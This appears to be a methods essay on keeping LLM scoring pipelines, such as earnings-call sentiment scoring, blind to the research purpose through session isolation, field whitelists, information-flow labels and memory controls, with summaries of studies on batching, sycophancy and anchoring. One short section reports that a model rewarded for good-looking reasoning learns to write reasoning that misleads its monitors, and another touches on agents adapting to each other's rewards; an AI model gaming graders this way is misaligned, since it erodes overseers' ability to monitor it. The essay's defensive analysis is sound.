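A placebo matters here because even a second run of the unchanged prompt could produce a positive slope. Suppose that S and S′ are two equally noisy readings of the same sentiment. The best forecast gives them equal weight, k, and

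$$kS + kS' = 2k\,S + k\,(S'-S)$$

The slope on the difference is then half the slope on S. The goal-blind slope before the cutoff was 1.347, so noise alone could give a Diff slope of about 0.67, close to the 0.709 observed. But noise should have the same effect after the cutoff, when the Diff slope was only 0.096. The evidence for leakage therefore comes mainly from the drop at the cutoff, rather than the size of the earlier slope. The drop is of borderline statistical significance once the regression controls for company size and book-to-market ratio (p = 0.053).

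### What an isolated call contains

Session isolation means running each measurement in a new context that holds nothing from earlier exchanges. For the earnings calls, a researcher could do this in five steps:

1. Send one transcript per call and ask for one score.
2. Build every request from the same template, so that only the transcript changes.
3. Include no earlier turns. This rules out the model's previous scores as well as any discussion of the project.
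4. Give the model no shared scratch files or output folders, and no tools that it doesn't need.
5. Run the scoring under separate credentials or in a separate workspace that can't open the rest of the project. This can also keep out stored user memory.

The fifth step enforces the fourth, because a model with permission to open the project folder may open it regardless of what the template contains.

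The main providers' interfaces make most of this easy, but a call is isolated only if the researcher leaves certain settings alone. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless" and explains how to add earlier messages to it. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists a field for the ID of a previous response, which continues a conversation stored on the provider's servers, and another for a stored prompt template. A scoring script should leave the first field empty. If it uses the second, it should fix the template's version so that a colleague can't change the instructions partway through a study.

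Sending a model's earlier output back to it also carries history forward. OpenAI returns the reasoning from its reasoning models as encrypted items, so a researcher who sends back the complete output includes reasoning they can't read to check whether it concerns the purpose. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, callers of the older Chat Completions interface have to manage the conversation themselves, while the newer interface can store it for them. Moving an old scoring script to the newer interface therefore adds ways for history to carry over.

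Anthropic likewise describes its Messages interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with each request. With a beta feature called message threads, Anthropic stores the conversation and each request contains only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, which is long enough for a script to score many transcripts in one thread by mistake.

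Storage alone doesn't break isolation, because a saved response affects a later call only if that call refers to it. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and keeps items attached to a stored conversation without that limit. Turning storage off is still a useful precaution because it prevents later calls from referring to the response by accident. Prompt caching doesn't break isolation either, since it reuses the computation for text that several requests share and adds no text to any of them.

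A properly isolated call still includes the system prompt, the template and any tool definitions, along with any cues in them, such as the ticker and the month-end date in the goal-blind prompt.

### Scoring many texts in one context

Researchers often put many texts in one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether the verdict on one text depends on the others in the prompt. They used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: judging whether social-media comments are harmful, grading short science answers, and inferring star ratings from reviews. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and then in random batches of 25. Xie and Alanwar reshuffled the batches and counted how many decisions changed.

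On harm and grading, putting the items in new batches changed 11–22% of decisions. Trivial changes, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. One model graded a correct answer as correct when it saw the answer alone and in one batch, but as partially correct in two other batches, each time with high confidence. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions. On star ratings, where the right answer is usually obvious, the smaller models changed only 3–4%.

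A verdict can be influenced by the other texts in the batch and by the verdicts the model has already written on earlier ones. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it gave a verdict and edited its context. Swapping in the earlier verdicts from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and swapping in the other batch's texts changed 9–26%. Deleting the model's previous verdicts from a shared context would therefore remove only part of the batch's influence.

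Averaging over several batches doesn't fully solve the problem either. After a majority vote over nine orderings of each batch, 52–60% of the disagreements between two sets of batches remained. The majority verdict over 15 different random batches differed from the verdict on the same item judged alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases. So some of the effect is a consistent shift. Gemma-4, for example, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them alone and 31% when it saw them in batches.

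Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about batching. They had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets that trained assistants had already coded. For six of the models, accuracy with batches of 100 was within 2 percentage points of accuracy on single tweets, and batching cut token costs by more than 80%. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27–36 points at the largest batch sizes, but few researchers would use batches that large (250 or more).

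The two results are compatible, because accuracy can stay the same while many individual labels change. For yes-or-no decisions, let e_A and e_B be the shares of wrong decisions under two ways of batching, and e_AB the share that are wrong under both. The share of decisions that differ is

$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$$

If both versions are 80% accurate, they could agree on every item, or they could make mistakes on entirely different items and disagree on 40% of them. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets only once, so we can't tell from their design where in this range their models fall. Xie and Alanwar didn't test commercial models, which may be more stable than the small open ones.

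Whether this matters depends on the analysis. A researcher who only needs the share of tweets about some topic can tolerate changes that cancel out. Errors related to a variable in the regression are worse. For example, if a researcher sorts earnings calls by industry and then sends them in batches of 25, companies in the same industry would share neighbours, and any resulting shift could look like an industry effect.

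Conversation history has a similar influence when the items arrive one at a time. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history changed the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty, so starting a new session after every 20 items would probably not help much. The effect was about twice as large on items the model was undecided about without the history.

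The direction of Temkit's effect is less certain than its existence. The paper describes the models as conforming to their earlier answers, which should give a positive bias score under its formula, but it reports an average of −0.054. Either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong. The standardised effect could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32, depending on how one counts the 7% of responses that Temkit's software couldn't classify as yes or no.

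These experiments show that other items affect a score even when nobody has mentioned a downstream use. A batch could also make the purpose easier to infer, though this has not been tested. For example, 25 transcripts with tickers and month-end dates look more like a dataset for a regression than one transcript does.

Asking for several measures at once raises the same concern. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* finds that asking for several fields together rather than separately changes the answers, though mostly by small to moderate amounts.

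*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws a parallel with surveys, where earlier questions influence the answers to later ones. In a scoring prompt, a neighbouring field can also reveal the purpose. For example, a request for sentiment is hardly goal-blind when the prompt also asks for the expected share price reaction.

Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item, at least for ambiguous ones. Xie and Alanwar do too, and add that caching the shared instructions recovers most of the extra cost. For earnings calls, the extra cost is small even without caching. Batching saves money by sending the instructions once instead of many times, which matters when the texts are as short as tweets. But the goal-blind prompt is only a few lines long and a transcript runs to thousands of words, so nearly all the tokens are in the transcripts, which the researcher has to pay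 for either way.

### Reviewing work in a fresh session

Developers also use fresh sessions for review because they think a model reviews work it has just produced too leniently. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 items, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, all in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed each item three times under each of four conditions. The measure is F1, which combines the share of reported problems that match a planted error with the share of planted errors found.

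The first version of the preprint, from March 2026, claimed a clear gain for review in a fresh session. It tested only the first of the three runs, where the gain was large, but stated that the ranking held in all three. Song withdrew most of these claims in a reanalysis published in October 2026.

| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
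| Same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

Song excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been real model output. Without that run, the fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review is 1.5 points and not significant (p = 0.26), though including the run would have made it significant (p = 0.043). The fresh session still beats a second review in the same session, 28.6% to 21.7% (p = 0.004).

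A difference in language complicates even that comparison. The fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session ones in Korean. The software that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors the fresh sessions found. On the other hand, the model may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions.

The two fresh-session conditions don't have this problem, since both produced reviews in English. They differ mainly in whether the reviewer saw the original request. Reviewers who hadn't seen it scored 4.8 points higher, a difference that narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

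A companion preprint, Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the same restriction with reviewer models from other developers. Each model reviewed the work with and without the requirements the author had received.

| Reviewer | With requirements | Without | Change | Change if failed sessions score zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
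| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | +3.0 | +0.9 |

With failed sessions excluded, withholding the requirements appears to help the weaker models and make no difference to the strongest. The pattern disappears when those sessions count as reviews that found nothing, and Song didn't test any of the changes for significance. Eight of the 14 failures were Gemini 2.5 Flash sessions without the requirements, so excluding them makes that condition look better. Requirements also describe what the work should do, not its downstream use, and a reviewer may need them to notice that something is missing.

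Both preprints have a single author and have not been peer reviewed. Claude Code wrote the analysis scripts and helped draft the text, and the same model family produced the work under review, the planted errors and the same-model reviews. No raw output survives from the same-model reviews. The matching software can count a finding as correct if it points to the right line but describes the wrong problem, and Song didn't check the matches by hand. Song deserves credit for publishing the correction, but these data are too weak to show that a fresh session or a restricted reviewer improves review in general.

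A better argument for using a different model as the reviewer is that a fresh session removes the conversation but leaves the weights, which may themselves lead a model to favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical conversations, models ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did. Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first to eighth place as the conversations grew from two turns to eight, yet it overrated its own at every length.

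A second model may also find different errors. In Song's data, one fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Adding a second model doesn't protect against the influence of a purpose stated in the context, because the second model receives the same statement.

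### Passing only approved fields

Many projects now divide the work among several model calls, with one retrieving documents, another summarising them and a third scoring the summaries. Isolating the scoring call doesn't help if the summary it receives already reflects the purpose.

One solution is a coordinator that knows the purpose and gives each step only the fields on an approved list. For the earnings calls, the list might look like this:

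| Step | Receives | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve | Ticker, month | Transcript |
| Clean | Transcript | Transcript without the vendor's header and notes |
| Score | Random ID, clean transcript, definition of sentiment | ID, score |
| Merge | IDs and scores, key linking IDs to companies, returns | Dataset |
| Analyse | Dataset, regression plan | Result |

The scoring step doesn't need the ticker or the month as separate fields, because the coordinator can use the random ID to match scores with companies afterwards. A list of approved fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it automatically excludes any column later added to the source data, such as "next_month_return", even if nobody thought to forbid it.

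The coordinator should preferably be ordinary software, because a language model that knows the purpose could reveal it in the instructions it writes for each step. If a project uses a model as coordinator, the model can choose which step to run next while a fixed template supplies the wording.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single unnecessary field can matter. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also labeled the text a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from those below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

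Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the extra fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its grades by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1 by 0.41. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed almost no change.

In the cases that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, adding the fields changed the grades a good deal, but how high the earlier score was within the failing range made little difference. The models may have responded mainly to the previous judge's rejection of the text, rather than to the exact score. The experiment can't settle this, because the attempt number appeared together with the score.

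Neither a warning to disregard the extra fields nor a request to reason step by step reduced the overall effect on grades in the case tested. This is a good reason to remove a field instead of telling the model to ignore it. The result is also relevant to pipelines that retry failed items, where developers may be tempted to include the previous score in the new request.

### The case manager and sequential unmasking

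Forensic laboratories face a similar problem with human examiners. A fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may be more likely to see a match. Some laboratories therefore have a case manager who talks to the investigators, knows the whole case and decides what the examiner needs. The examiner then compares the prints without hearing about the confession. The coordinator in a scoring pipeline plays the same role as the case manager.

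DNA from a crime scene is often a damaged mixture from several people, and interpreting it takes judgement. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's profile may find that profile in an ambiguous mixture. Under sequential unmasking, the examiner interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. If the examiner later revises the interpretation, the original record remains.

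A researcher could treat a transcript the same way. The model first scores a version without the company's name, and the software saves that score. The coordinator then releases the name, and the model scores the transcript again. Calls with a large difference between the two scores need a closer look, though, as with any masked text, the difference doesn't measure bias by itself.

Order matters for people because they can't forget the suspect's profile after seeing it, but a language model can score the named and unnamed versions in separate sessions, in either order. Separate sessions are also better than revealing the name halfway through a conversation, because the model would then have its first score in context when it gave the second.

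### Labels that follow the data

An approved list controls which fields enter a step, but a field with an innocent name can contain material that someone produced with the purpose in mind. Information-flow labels, a technique from computer security, address this by recording where data came from. Each piece of data carries a set of labels, L, and anything a step produces inherits the labels of everything the step read:

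$$L(\text{output}) = L(\text{input}_1) \cup L(\text{input}_2) \cup \dots$$

The rule has to be this strict for language models because nobody can tell from a summary which inputs influenced it. Security engineers mainly use such labels in agent systems to stop instructions hidden in an untrusted web page or email from triggering an action. The same labels can also track information about purpose and outcomes.

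Suppose the pipeline has two labels, "purpose" and "outcome", and the scoring step accepts only data with neither.

| Data | Made from | Labels | May the scoring step read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | Original source | None | Yes |
| Regression plan | Original source | Purpose | No |
| Share returns | Original source | Outcome | No |
| Summary A | Transcript | None | Yes |
| Summary B | Transcript, regression plan | Purpose | No |
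| Score | Summary A | None | Yes |
| Regression result | Score, returns, regression plan | Purpose, outcome | No |
| Revised scoring prompt | Old prompt, regression result | Purpose, outcome | No |

Summary B might not mention returns, but the model that wrote it had read the regression plan and could have kept only the passages most relevant to share prices. The label blocks the summary even though a search for suspicious words would not flag it.

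The last row concerns the researcher as much as the model. If a researcher looks at the regression result, rewrites the scoring prompt and runs the scores again, the new prompt reflects the outcome even if its wording is neutral. The revision is still allowed under this label, but someone has to approve it explicitly, and it's best to test the new prompt on fresh data.

Labels tend to accumulate. Once an early step has read the regression plan, everything after it carries the label "purpose", and the scoring step can't run. The pipeline then needs a controlled way to remove labels. For example, a step that knows the purpose could be allowed to return only "in English" or "not in English" for each transcript. This can still leak a little information, because a step can affect the results by choosing which transcripts to keep.

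The labels also cover only what passes through the software, so they miss anything the model remembers about a company or infers from the form of the template.

### Hiding reasoning from graders

Developers also restrict which fields pass between models for other reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it hides a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before an answer, from the automated graders used in training. A grader that saw this reasoning could reward the model for making it look good. The model would then learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make it less useful to people who monitor it for misbehaviour.

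In training, the developer hides the reasoning from the grader, just as the researcher hides a field from the scorer in the scoring pipeline. The developer does this to protect the reasoning rather than the score, because the grades will change the weights of the model that wrote the reasoning.

### Can a purpose emerge between agents?

Cao and colleagues argue that the problem is worse when models work together. In their account, one agent's output becomes another's input, and the second agent's evaluation acts as a reward signal for the first. Over repeated interactions, the first agent adapts to whatever the second rewards, so a downstream use can emerge without anyone stating it. They base this argument on an analogy to reward-seeking behaviour in other systems and did not run any experiments with interacting agents.

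The argument holds only if the evaluation can get back to the first agent. Separate calls in a pipeline don't change the weights, so the first agent can adapt only if the second agent's evaluations enter its context, perhaps through a shared conversation, a file or a prompt that someone revised in response. If the pipeline only passes scores forwards, the scoring step has nothing to adapt to. It can still guess the purpose from its own prompt, but that doesn't depend on interaction between agents.

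An experiment could test this by showing one group of scoring agents how useful a forecasting agent found their earlier scores, and giving another group no feedback. If the argument is right, the first group's scores should drift towards what the forecasting agent finds useful, and the drift should grow with each round.

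## Controlling persistent memory

A new session starts without the earlier messages, but the software may add persistent memory (the input m) saved from them. A stored note about the regression could affect a sentiment score much as the goal-aware sentence did, though Cao and colleagues didn't test persistent memory.

### From one conversation to the next

Memory comes from a separate module that developers add to the model, as RAND explains in *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*. The module extracts notes from conversations, stores them, retrieves some of them when a new request arrives, and inserts those into the prompt:

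$$m = \text{insert}\big(\text{retrieve}(\text{extract}(h_1, \dots, h_k),\, q)\big)$$

Here h_1 to h_k are the earlier conversations and q is the new request. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant in March to help plan a regression of stock returns on earnings-call sentiment. In April the researcher opens a new chat and pastes in the goal-blind prompt.

At the extraction stage, a model reads the March conversation and, without being asked, writes something like "User is testing whether earnings-call sentiment predicts stock returns." Claude saves notes by topic while the user chats and is meant to remember project details and ongoing work, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process in ChatGPT, called "dreaming," that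 picks out useful information from the chat history. A research purpose is the kind of fact these systems are meant to save.

Persistent memory can include much more than a list of notes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists these possible sources: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), files, and connected apps such as Gmail. The model could therefore learn the purpose of its output from an email to a co-author about the regression, even if the researcher never mentioned that purpose in a chat.

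When retrieving memories, some systems insert everything they have stored, while others select what seems relevant. Selection may not exclude the note that the researcher wants to keep out. A request to score the sentiment of an earnings call closely resembles a note about earnings-call sentiment, so a good relevance filter would probably retrieve that note.

The software then inserts the selected notes and instructions for using them, usually in the system prompt. The April chat looks new to the researcher, but its context contains a statement very close to the goal-aware sentence.

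Agents that work with files have another kind of memory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two sets of notes that Claude Code loads into each session, which otherwise begins with an empty context window. The user writes instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and the model writes its own notes, called auto memory. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of auto memory into every session. If the project's CLAUDE.md file mentions a trading signal, every scoring session run from the project folder starts with that information. Subagents, which an agent starts for smaller tasks, can also keep their own memory.

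Persistent memory is improving, which makes it more likely to carry a purpose from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to OpenAI's own figures, quoted by Windows Report.

### What experiments on memory have measured

Three recent studies of how stored text changes a model's answers measured sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter a user) and the influence of memories on unrelated questions. None of them stored a note about how a score would be used and then asked the model for that score, so we can only infer, though reasonably, that a stored purpose would affect a measurement similarly. A direct experiment would score the same transcripts with no memory, with a note about the regression, and with an equally long note about an unrelated project.

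#### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a study chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, and a typical conversation was about 34,000 tokens long. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

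Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile that a prompt had distilled from that conversation.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
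| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Jain and colleagues report the largest increase, for Gemini, as "+45%". This figure is a coefficient from a linear regression on an outcome of 0 or 1, so the unit is percentage points, and Gemini's rate rose from 30% to about 75%. The regression has separate terms for men, for liberals and for liberal men, so the 45 points strictly describe only the eight of 38 participants who were neither men nor liberals. The differences between these groups weren't significant, so the average increase across all participants may well be similar.

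The short profile had a larger effect than the conversation it came from, but only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The researchers suspect that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, with no personal content, also raised sycophancy, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

A second test concerned political views. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, each suggested government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation. The students rated how closely each answer matched their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. The conversation alone made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's politics. Students rated the accuracy of that inference on a five-step scale, and each step up improved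 the match by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

This fits the account of purpose as a hidden variable, where a cue changes the output only if the model can infer something from it. But the test used full conversations rather than memory profiles, so it provides little evidence about memory itself. The same students also rated both the inferences and the answers, and the regression has no separate term for students who rate everything highly. Such students could produce part of the association.

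#### Where a memory system adds bias

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tested three commercial memory systems. Mem0 stores short notes in plain text, Zep arranges them in a graph, and MemOS adds details such as the period a note applies to. The paper's benchmark, MIST, contains 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each question, language models simulated a short chat in which a user expresses a misconception that favours a particular wrong answer. The tested model then answered the question with no context, with the whole chat, or with what a memory system had extracted from the chat.

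If y⁰ is the answer without context, y the answer with it, a the correct answer and b the one the user's misconception favours, the measure is

$$\text{sycophancy} = P(y = b \mid y^0 = a)$$

It is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's error. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
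| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral dilemmas, Mem0 supplied an average of only 47 tokens per question, or a sentence or two, but this cut accuracy from 94.8% to 55.7%. The effect on science questions was much smaller. Rating the tone of an earnings call is more like making a judgement than solving a physics problem, so memory might affect it more than it affected the science questions. However, the moral dilemmas may be a special case, because a model may read a stored moral belief as a statement of whose values it should apply.

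Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction. To test this, they swapped the content and the way the prompt presented it. The table shows sycophancy on the moral dilemmas. The last figure comes from their main runs with GPT-5.2.

| Content | Presented as memories | Minimal prompt | Presented as a chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracted notes | 31.2% | 27.7% | 20.0% |
| Original conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% | About 6% |

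Replacing the conversation with extracted notes added 10 to 15 points, depending on the presentation. But presenting the same content as memories instead of as a chat added 11 to 15. Extraction clearly does a good deal of the harm, but on these questions the wrapper around the notes did about as much. (On science questions extraction had the larger share, though every rate was below 4%.)

Extraction probably does harm by leaving out information. Mem0 works mainly from the user's messages, so it tends to lose the assistant's corrections. When the simulated assistant challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, sycophancy fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but hardly changed with Mem0 (43.7% to 42.1%). When the user also admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%.

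Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary that covered both speakers reduced sycophancy from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. The summaries were about as short as ordinary notes, so brevity doesn't explain the higher sycophancy with those notes. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced the rate only to 26.5%. Both fixes were tested only on Mem0, and the summaries have no way to reconcile new information with old.

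The same loss could occur when a user states a purpose. If a researcher says, "I'll use the scores to predict returns, but rate only the tone," a system that stores short facts may keep the purpose and drop the instruction to rate only the tone.

#### Memories from another part of life

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memories affect questions they have nothing to do with. Each of its 500 test cases pairs a question with 4 to 16 invented memories in the system prompt. In 200 cases, the memories come from one domain, such as education, and are irrelevant to a question from another, such as health. Another 200 test whether a stored belief makes the model agree with the user on a question that calls for an objective answer. The last 100 have questions that can't be answered well without a memory.

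Across 18 models, the median failure rate was about 98% for sycophancy and 53% for influence between domains, where rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

These rates don't measure how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. The researchers generated the cases with a search that rewarded model failures, and they counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. If the three answers were independent and all cases equally hard, a rate of 53% would mean that about 22% of single answers failed. The specific memories did matter, because failures between domains fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases.

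In one of the patterns identified, which is close to the earnings-call problem, a phrase in the question matched a phrase in a memory. Models failed in 52.5% of these cases.

### Limiting retrieval to relevant memories

A developer can try to keep the useful memories and filter out the rest. A common method turns each memory and the request into lists of numbers called embeddings, and inserts only memories whose similarity to the request exceeds a threshold. Pulipaka and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 60% and recorded the average failure rates:

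| Failure | No threshold | 60% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant memory affects the answer | 50% | 0% |
| Stored belief makes the answer sycophantic | 88% | 14% |
| Model misses some or all of the relevant memories | 20% | 97% |

At the strict setting, the filter is almost the same as having no memory. Letting a second model choose the memories was less drastic. It cut cross-domain failures from 50% to 31% but left sycophancy nearly unchanged, and it raised the share of relevant memories missed from 19% to 27%.

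These filters are much better at keeping a recipe preference out of a legal question than at keeping knowledge of a purpose from influencing a score. The note about the regression belongs to the same domain as the transcript, so restricting retrieval to finance would let it through. A researcher would need a rule based on what a note may be used for, such as one that lets definitions but not plans reach the scoring step. Such a rule applies the idea of a pipeline's approved list of fields to memory.

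### What each setting leaves in place

The main chat products offer several ways to switch memory off, and the names of these options can be misleading. The table summarises the documentation that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

| Setting | What it keeps out | What can still reach the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, Memory off | Remembered information used for personalisation | Custom instructions, which are a separate feature |
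| ChatGPT, temporary chat, Personalized | Nothing already stored; the chat only adds no new memories | Existing memories, custom instructions, plugins |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat, Unpersonalized | Memories, custom instructions, plugins | The text and files of the chat itself |
| ChatGPT, project-only memory | Saved memories and chats from outside the project | Project instructions, project files, other chats in the project |
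| Claude, Memory off for one chat | Account and project memory, searches of past chats | Probably personal preferences and styles |
| Claude, incognito chat | Existing memory | Personal preferences and styles |
| Claude project, "Use account memory" off | Memory from outside the project | The project's own memory |
| Claude Code, new session | The previous conversation | CLAUDE.md files and auto memory |

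OpenAI also says that in rare high-risk situations, ChatGPT may use limited safety-related context from earlier conversations regardless of the user's settings. This is unlikely to matter for earnings calls.

Temporary chats are the easiest memory control to get wrong. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they are personalised by default, and the user has to choose the unpersonalised version before sending the first message. Temporary chats gained access to saved memories in late August 2026, according to *ChatGPT*, Zahn's (2026) news report for Notebookcheck. An earlier lab protocol that only tells people to use a temporary chat may therefore no longer keep memory out. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, and its contents can then inform later sessions.

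Project-only memory limits a chat to context from its own project, which is often the wrong limit. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a chat in such a project can use the project's other chats. If the researcher discusses the regression in one chat and scores transcripts in another, the setting excludes unrelated chats from outside the project but still gives the model access to the purpose of the scores. Scoring the transcripts in a separate project, with no files or instructions about the analysis, would fix this. Sharing a project automatically makes its memory project-only, and the model can then use any colleague's chat about the regression as context. Users can't see a list of what project memory holds, and a change to the setting may take a few hours to take effect.

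By default, a chat in a Claude project draws on both the project's memory and the user's general memory, and chats outside the project can also use what Claude saved inside it. The general memory also covers Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating office tasks. Claude Code was still separate in August 2026, as TechRepublic reported in *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*.

Incognito chats in Claude leave out memory, but the model can still see personal preferences and styles, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. It would therefore see a preference such as "I'm a quantitative investor, so relate your answers to share prices" whenever it produced a score. Google is gradually releasing a broader option for Gemini, with one switch that controls whether a single chat uses past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps.

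Starting Claude Code in a new, empty folder should keep it from loading the old project's CLAUDE.md file and auto memory, because both are tied to the old folder. CLAUDE.md files for the user or the whole organisation still apply.

### Deletion, expiry and the weights

Deleting the March conversation doesn't necessarily delete the note that the software made from it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic state this for their products. To remove the information from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory and the original chat, and also remove it from the memory summary, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the information from its source. If the user turns memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats still in the history. Claude has separate options for pausing memory, which keeps the notes for later, and resetting it, which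 permanently deletes them all.

Automatic expiry is a weak control for this problem. Some organisations set a retention period, and Claude's memory entries disappear if they go that long without an update. A note about an active research project tends to keep getting updated, so it could outlast all the other entries. Project memory is exempt and lasts until someone deletes the project.

Saving a memory entry doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it doesn't either. Deletion therefore removes a purpose that exists only as a stored note, but not an outcome the model learned in training.

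A conversation can affect a later model's weights if the developer trains on it. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from its business and education workspaces. Deleting a memory entry won't undo training that has already happened. A model probably won't learn anything usable from one researcher's plan among so much other text, but switching the setting off has no downside.

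### Keeping the useful part

Memory does help when a request depends on it. In the 100 *PersistBench* cases that need a memory, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use everything relevant in only 2%, and the median model in 16.5%. Some models avoid harm partly by ignoring what they have stored. GPT-4o had one of the lowest cross-domain failure rates, at 13%, but missed relevant memories in 53% of the cases that needed them. Across all 18 models, though, the two failure rates are only weakly correlated (r = −0.38), and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both tests. *PersistBench* designed these cases to make memory necessary or clearly helpful, so the results measure how well models use relevant memories, not how often an ordinary request benefits from one.

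A scoring task may well need stored knowledge, such as the project's definition of sentiment or a rule for calls that end without investor questions. The researcher can copy these into the prompt template and leave out the regression plan. The template also stays the same until someone edits it, but product memory changes as the researcher works. A transcript scored on Friday could therefore get a different context from one scored on Monday, even with an identical prompt.

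Once the definitions are in the template, the simplest control is to send each transcript through the provider's API with no memory layer. The memory features of commercial chatbots aren't available through the API, which Jain and colleagues give as the reason they had to build their own profiles. Memory can still be added if the researcher's software uses a service such as Mem0, or if an agent makes the calls and includes its notes. Otherwise m is empty, so the researcher doesn't need to check memory settings or delete stored memories.

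## Auditing a pipeline for leaked purpose

A scoring call with no history and no memory can still reveal the purpose through its template, and a later change to the software can undo the isolation without anyone noticing. An audit looks at what reaches the model and at whether it changes the scores. It has five steps, roughly in order of cost:

1. Record the complete request behind every score.
2. Give that request to several models and ask what the output is for.
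3. Score the same items with and without one suspected cue.
4. Compare results before and after the model's knowledge cutoff.
5. Check a sample of scores against labels from people who don't know the purpose.

### Recording what the model receives

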